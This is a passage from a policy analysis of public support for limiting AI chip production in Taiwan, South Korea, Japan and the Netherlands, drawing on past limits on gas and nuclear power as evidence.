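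China would be the difficult country, because it could refuse to join and expand its own chip industry, or join and have a say over the others. Of the four publics, the Taiwanese and the Japanese would find it hardest to accept China having that say. An experiment that varied only the number of countries would miss this, because voters care which countries take part. In mid-2024, an online conjoint experiment in six countries, including Japan, varied both the number of states in an international AI agreement and who led the drafting (China, the United States, the EU, the UN or others). It was about AI governance in general, so it can serve as a model for a question on chips but cannot replace one.

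The public's dislike of heavy sanctions could reduce support for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which a country that withdrew would lose its advanced chipmaking equipment.

AI risk is also less familiar than global warming. By 2013 people had heard about climate change for more than two decades, and many had a firm opinion on it. Opinions about superintelligence seem newer, since 24% were unsure about banning it. A campaign or an accident could therefore raise or lower support for a chip limit faster than support for a climate agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where accidents have strongly affected views on regulation.

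A better survey for the four countries would copy the climate design but use different features. It would vary the size of the cut, the loss of jobs and exports, which of the other producers took part, whether China did, who inspected the factories, and whether foreign buyers paid compensation. It would also need to let respondents choose to stay out while the others signed. The Taiwanese version should include an American security guarantee as a feature, and the Dutch version should vary whether Washington or Brussels had negotiated the deal.

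## Gas and nuclear power: earlier decisions to limit an industry

Past government decisions are better evidence than surveys of what voters will tolerate. All four chip producers have limited an energy industry because of its dangers, or come under pressure to do so. The Netherlands closed one of the world's largest gas fields. Taiwan shut down its last nuclear reactor in 2025. South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish two reactors, and Japan left most of its reactors idle for years after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

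### The Netherlands: closing the Groningen gas field

Natural gas lies under much of the northern province of Groningen, and extracting it causes earthquakes. *Groningers before Gas*, the 2023 report of the parliamentary inquiry into gas extraction there, puts Dutch earnings from the field since 1963 at about €363 billion. For years the operator, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, denied any link between gas extraction and earthquakes. In August 2012 the strongest quake so far, of magnitude 3.6, hit the village of Huizinge. Residents began to file thousands of damage reports, and in January 2013 the mining regulator advised the government to cut production as much and as soon as possible.

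| Year | Groningen output, billion m³ | State revenue from all Dutch gas | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 47.8 | €15.5bn | Huizinge earthquake |
| 2013 | 53.9 | €16.1bn | Regulator advises deep cuts |
| 2014 | 42.4 | €10.9bn | First cap, at 42.5 billion m³ |
| 2015 | 28.1 | €5.5bn | Highest administrative court annuls the extraction decisions |
| 2016 | 27.6 | €2.7bn | Cabinet lowers the cap from 27 to 24 billion m³ |
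| 2017 | 23.6 | €2.9bn | Court rules that residents' safety must weigh fully in decisions |
| 2018 | 18.8 | €2.5bn | Another strong earthquake; cabinet decides to stop by 2030 |

The output figures come from *Natural gas revenues almost 417 billion euros*, published by CBS, the national statistics office. The revenue column shows the yearly rise in CBS's running total, at 2018 prices.

The government first responded to the regulator's advice by letting production rise to its highest level since 1981. For 2014 the economics minister proposed a cap of 40 billion cubic metres, but the finance minister objected to the loss of revenue and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion. Court rulings and further earthquakes then led to lower caps. The committee of inquiry concluded that money had dominated these decisions until 2018. By then the economy had recovered and gas was bringing in much less, so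 the government could afford to stop production. The economics minister could also tell his colleagues that ending production early would save money on damage claims and on strengthening houses.

Between 2013 and 2018, Dutch gas production fell by 56% and the state's revenue from it by 84%, so lower gas prices must explain part of the loss. Mining, which is mostly gas in the Netherlands, shrank from 3.4% to 1.0% of GDP. That drop of 2.4 points is about as large as the 2.5% of GDP that Taiwan would lose in the earlier example of a one-fifth cut in chip sales. The Dutch also left about 450 billion cubic metres of gas in the ground, according to JPT's *Groningen gas field to shut down for good*. At 20 cents per cubic metre, roughly a typical wholesale price in the 2010s, that gas would be worth €90 billion before production costs. Shell and ExxonMobil have gone to arbitration over whether the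 state owes them compensation.

Households kept their heating throughout. Groningen gas contains less energy than most other gas, so Dutch boilers could not burn imported gas directly, but the network operator could make it suitable by adding nitrogen. The economy ministry had long argued that deep cuts would endanger supply. The committee found no sign that the ministry had actively looked for ways round the problem before 2018, and each cut the regulator advised proved feasible. The Netherlands now imports more than 70% of the gas it uses, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage sectorakkoord gaswinning in de energietransitie* (2026).

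More than 1,600 quakes in Groningen have damaged some 85,000 buildings at least once (Dutch News, *Groningen gas fields to close permanently in October 2024*, 2023), and the state has promised the region €22 billion (Holland Times, *Groningen receives 22 billion euros in compensation for earthquake damage*). University of Groningen researchers, who have surveyed the province since 2013, found that residents accepted gas production less and less (*Acceptance gas extractions continues to diminish*, 2018).

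People elsewhere in the country also wanted to go further than the cabinet. *Opiniepeiling Gaswinning en gasgebruik*, published by the environmental campaign group Milieudefensie, reports that 57% of the Dutch and 74% of Groningers considered the 2016 cut too small. Among users of an online voting guide on green issues, 88% in Groningen and 82% elsewhere wanted extraction to end, according to Duurzaamnieuws. They had chosen to use the guide, so they were probably greener than most voters. But more than 40% of those who supported the PVV or the VVD also wanted extraction to end, although neither party did.

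The committee of inquiry nevertheless concluded that Groningers had received little solidarity from the rest of the country. This is consistent with the polls if the issue mattered little to people outside the province. The VVD supplied the prime minister and the economics minister during the years of high production, and it remained the largest party at the 2017 election.

The closure went ahead despite record gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The government capped output at 2.8 billion cubic metres for the year to October 2023 and then ended normal production, according to NewsBase's *Dutch Senate clears law on Groningen's permanent closure*. In April 2024 the Senate approved a law to close the field permanently, after threatening to delay it over security of supply (NL Times' *Senate approves permanent closure of Groningen gas field* (2024)).

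Support for the closure now looks weaker. In March 2026, during a war in Iran that raised energy prices, the Dutch polling company Motivaction found that 47% of 1,080 people thought reopening the field was a good idea, though only 36% in the north agreed. Motivaction does not state how it chose its sample. JA21 has drafted a bill to keep part of the field as an emergency reserve. In October, the regional governments asked the party not to submit it, because residents had been promised that the field would stay shut (Westerwolde Actueel's *Initiatiefwet JA21 zet basis onder herstel van Groningen en Noord-Drenthe onder druk* (2026)). Supporters of a reserve have little time, because engineers had closed about 70 of some 300 wells by March, and the research organisation TNO says that wells filled with concrete cannot be reopened (Hart van Nederland's *TNO steunt plan JA21*).

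### Taiwan: three votes on nuclear power

Taiwan has never had a serious reactor accident, but the Fukushima accident strengthened its anti-nuclear movement. After large protests in 2014, the government mothballed a nearly finished fourth nuclear plant that had cost about NT$280 billion (some $9 billion). The DPP won the presidency in 2016 and passed a law requiring every reactor to close by 2025. Taiwan has since held three referendums in which voters could object to these decisions.

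| Date | Question, in short | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline? | 59% | 41% | 55% |
| December 2021 | Start up the fourth plant? | 47% | 53% | 41% |
| August 2025 | Keep the Maanshan plant running if the authorities find it safe? | 74% | 26% | 30% |

The first vote succeeded and the legislature removed the deadline, but the government still let the reactors' licences expire one by one. The last reactor, Maanshan 2, stopped on 17 May 2025. By then it supplied only about 3% of the island's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*. Nuclear power had supplied between 15% and 20% in the early 2010s.

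In the August 2025 vote, 4,341,432 people voted to keep Maanshan open and 1,511,693 voted against, according to IFES (2025), an American organisation that tracks elections. The proposal still failed because the law requires yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, which was 5,000,523 people, about 660,000 more than voted yes (Focus Taiwan (2025)). In *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan's Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, Li, Ho and Chen attribute the low turnout partly to voter fatigue, since a major recall election had taken place less than a month earlier. The 2018 vote was on the same day as local elections, which brought more people to the polls.

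The DPP kept the presidency in 2020 and 2024, although a majority had voted in 2018 against its nuclear deadline. Presidential elections in Taiwan depend mainly on relations with China, so a voter could disagree with the DPP about reactors and still vote for it. This allowed the government to carry out a costly policy that many voters disliked.

That room has shrunk as electricity has become more important to the economy. *Taiwanese vote against restarting nuclear plant* (Dawn, 2025) reports that the closure increased concern about Taiwan's reliance on imported fuel to power its chip industry, among other things. *Majority Vote For Restart Of Taiwan Reactor* (Dalton, 2025) reports that after the referendum President Lai said Taiwan might reconsider nuclear power if it proved safe. By the end of 2025 the state power company was preparing a plan to restart Maanshan. The chip industry therefore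 gives Taiwanese voters a reason to drop a limit they have already lived with.

### South Korea: a panel that wanted both

Moon Jae-in won the South Korean presidency in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and scrap two reactors near Ulsan, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. But the project was almost 29% complete and had cost about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Moon handed the decision to a committee, which organised a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people study and discuss a subject before giving their opinion. The state nuclear company paused construction for three months and expected this to cost about 100 billion won, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

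The committee first interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, of whom 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop building them and 35.8% were undecided. It then invited 500 people to deliberate, of whom 478 came to the first meeting and 471 voted at the end. They received a 70-page book in which each side wrote its own chapter, and met for a final three days in October, according to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation.

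In the end, 59.5% of the panel wanted to finish the reactors, and 53.2% wanted the country to reduce nuclear power (NucNet's *Construction set to resume as South Korea commission votes in favour* (2017)). At least 12.7% must have wanted both. With a margin of error of 3.6 points, only the majority for finishing the reactors was clear. Panel members often gave a stable power supply as a reason for finishing them, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

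Moon accepted the result, although doing so broke his campaign promise, and announced that the country would build no more new plants after these, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) argued that the panel had too little time and paid too little attention to people living near the plant, who had become more worried after an earthquake.

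South Korea did not follow the panel's second recommendation for long. Yoon Suk Yeol won the presidency in 2022 after promising to end the phase-out, revived two reactors that Moon had cancelled and planned new ones. Lee Jae-myung's government, from Moon's own party, decided in early 2026 to go ahead with two of the new reactors. Yoon won by less than one percentage point in a campaign that covered many other issues, so his victory does not show that voters rejected the phase-out. The policy had also had little effect on voters, because South Korea had about as many working reactors in 2022 as in 2017.

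### Japan: an anti-nuclear public and a pro-nuclear party

Japanese opinion turned against nuclear power over the months after the Fukushima accident. In April 2011, a month after the meltdowns, 41% of people polled by the Asahi Shimbun newspaper wanted less nuclear power or none, up from 28% in 2007. By June, nearly three-quarters of voters wanted to phase it out, at once or gradually. The two questions were worded differently, but the change is too large to be explained by wording alone.

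Reactors closed for inspection and did not reopen, partly because local governments withheld their consent. By 2014 all 48 were offline. They had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident, and power companies replaced most of it with imported gas, coal and oil. The economy ministry estimated the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 financial year, or 0.7% of GDP. Household electricity prices rose by about a quarter between 2010 and 2014.

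The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wanted to restart the reactors, and voters could easily have known this. Before the lower-house election of December 2014, 90.7% of the LDP's prospective candidates told Kyodo News that they supported restarts, while 72.2% of those from the main opposition party opposed them, according to The Japan Times' *Vast majority of ruling bloc candidates favor rebooting reactors* (2014). The LDP won that election, as well as those in 2012, 2017 and 2021. In 2014 it won a large majority of seats against a divided opposition with about a third of the party-list vote. Many people who opposed restarts must have stayed at home or voted on the economy.

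The LDP could lose where voters did treat reactors as the main issue. In October 2016 Ryuichi Yoneyama, a doctor who had lost all four of his previous elections, won the governorship of Niigata, home to the world's largest nuclear plant. He beat the LDP-backed favourite in a race where the plant's restart was the single issue on voters' minds, according to Ryall, a journalist in Tokyo. The plant did not restart a reactor until January 2026.

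National opinion has since moved towards the LDP's position, largely because of energy prices:

| Date | Poll | For restarts | Against | Undecided or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Nikkei, "if safety can be ensured" | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| February 2023 | Asahi, 1,181 people by telephone | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| December 2025 | Jiji | 44.7% | 26.1% | 29.2% |

Support in the Nikkei poll was 44% six months earlier, before fuel prices surged and Tokyo faced warnings of power shortages (The Japan Times (2022)). The Asahi poll was the first in its annual series since the accident to find a majority for restarts, according to World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*. Jiji's figure is lower, but many more people gave no opinion in its poll, and its figure for July 2022 was slightly higher (Adnkronos' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025)).

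Nuclear power supplied only 9.4% of Japan's electricity in the 2024 financial year, according to Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026). That was less than a third of its former share, although a government that wanted restarts had held power for most of the period. The new safety rules, the courts and the need for local consent kept the limit in place long after national voters stopped insisting on it.

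### When voters accepted a cost

The table compares the four cases on the things that might have made voters accept a cost.

| | Netherlands | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm at home | Earthquakes in one province | None | None | Meltdowns and evacuations |
| Compensation | €22bn promised to the region | Played little part | Played little part | Payments to evacuees |
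| Substitute supply | Imported and converted gas | Imported gas and coal | Hardly needed | Imported gas, coal and oil |
| Vote or panel | None | Three referendums | Panel of 471 | Local elections |
| Salience at national elections | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Status in 2026 | Closed, with a reserve under debate | Closed, with a restart under study | Policy reversed | Partly reversed |

The Netherlands and Japan bore the largest costs, and they were also the two countries where people had seen the damage at home. In Taiwan and South Korea, an accident abroad had made people more aware of a possible danger. Both adopted a phase-out, but within two years a majority of Taiwanese voters opposed the legal deadline, and South Korea's policy ended soon after the president who introduced it left office. Visible harm at home looks like the most important condition for a costly limit, although four cases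 cannot prove this and Taiwan did close all its reactors.

Other energy sources soon replaced the lost gas and nuclear power, so households kept their heating and light, and most felt the limits only through prices and taxes. When prices rose sharply, support for the limits fell in both the Netherlands and Japan.

Referendums and panels had less influence than one might expect. The Taiwanese government continued its nuclear phase-out after losing the 2018 vote, and later South Korean governments ignored half of what the panel had recommended. The panel's main effect was to let a president abandon a campaign promise without seeming to give in to the nuclear industry.

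Few voters treated nuclear power as a priority, so governments could go against majority opinion. In Taiwan, the DPP could close reactors that most referendum voters wanted to keep, and in Japan, the LDP could campaign for reactors that most people wanted to keep shut. Niigata was the exception, because the issue mattered more to voters there. A limit on chips would likewise matter most to voters in Hsinchu, Eindhoven and Icheon, where SK Hynix has its headquarters, but unlike voters in Niigata, they would defend the industry.

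### Which conditions a chip limit would meet

Supporters of a chip limit could not point to visible harm at home. The most dramatic AI incident so far, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, damaged no homes and forced nobody to leave their town in any of the four countries. Supporters would be asking voters to prevent something much worse that has not yet happened, as the anti-nuclear movements in Taiwan and South Korea did. It may also take a few months to tell whether an incident has changed opinion, since the largest shift in the Japanese polls of 2011 came between the first and third months after the Fukushima accident.

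Compensation would also work differently. In Groningen the state mainly paid people who had been harmed by the industry and welcomed the field's closure. With a chip limit, the claims would come from people harmed by the limit, such as engineers, suppliers and shareholders. Large companies would also make claims, as the arbitration over Groningen shows, and TSMC or SK Hynix could point to orders already signed. Any compensation the four governments had to pay would add to the cost taxpayers already bore through lower revenue.

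The closest equivalent to a substitute supply would be other chips. Samsung and SK Hynix could use part of their capacity for ordinary memory, which is also scarce, and TSMC could make more processors for phones and computers. A limit that covered only AI accelerators and their parts would still allow this. But these products usually earn less, and the extra supply would lower their prices, so they would replace only some of the lost income.

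Any of the four governments could organise a panel like South Korea's. In 2017 that panel recommended finishing the reactors already under construction but building fewer in future, and a panel on chips might well reach a similar compromise. Members could accept a ceiling on new capacity more readily than a cut in what existing factories make. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow such a ceiling. It would cost far less than the one-fifth cut in the earlier example, at least at first, but it would also do less to slow AI.

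### Do the energy cases mislead?

Two differences weaken the comparison. The harm in Groningen and at Fukushima was local and physical, so the governments were protecting identifiable fellow citizens. Gas and nuclear power were also not the leading exports of the countries that limited them. With a limit on chips, South Koreans would give up income from their largest export industry to protect people who mostly live elsewhere.

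The first reason is weaker than it seems, because most of the Dutch who lost gas revenue lived nowhere near the earthquakes. They gave up money for other people's safety, although their government asked them to only after nearly six years, several court rulings and more earthquakes. The accident in Japan turned many people in Taiwan and South Korea against nuclear power. Voters can therefore respond to a danger they have seen only on television, but the Taiwanese and Koreans had reactors of their own to fear. People in all four places would have to believe that AI built mostly in American and Chinese data centres could harm them at home.

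Dutch gas was a larger business than its present reputation suggests. Mining made up 6.9% of GDP in 1985, and the country's gas trade surplus totaled about €110 billion between 1996 and 2018, according to CBS. In 2013 gas still brought in about 5% of government revenue. The Dutch example is a fair guide to what a limit might mean for the Netherlands, where ASML's possible loss is smaller, and perhaps for Japan. It is a much poorer guide for South Korea and Taiwan, because none of the four countries has ever deliberately shrunk an industry on which so much of its growth depended.

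Timing makes the comparison even less favourable. The Dutch cabinet protected its gas revenue when the economy was weak and gave it up when growth came from elsewhere. In Taiwan and South Korea, much of the growth now comes from chips, so a limit on AI would cost their economies least after the AI boom had faded, when their governments would have less reason to want one.
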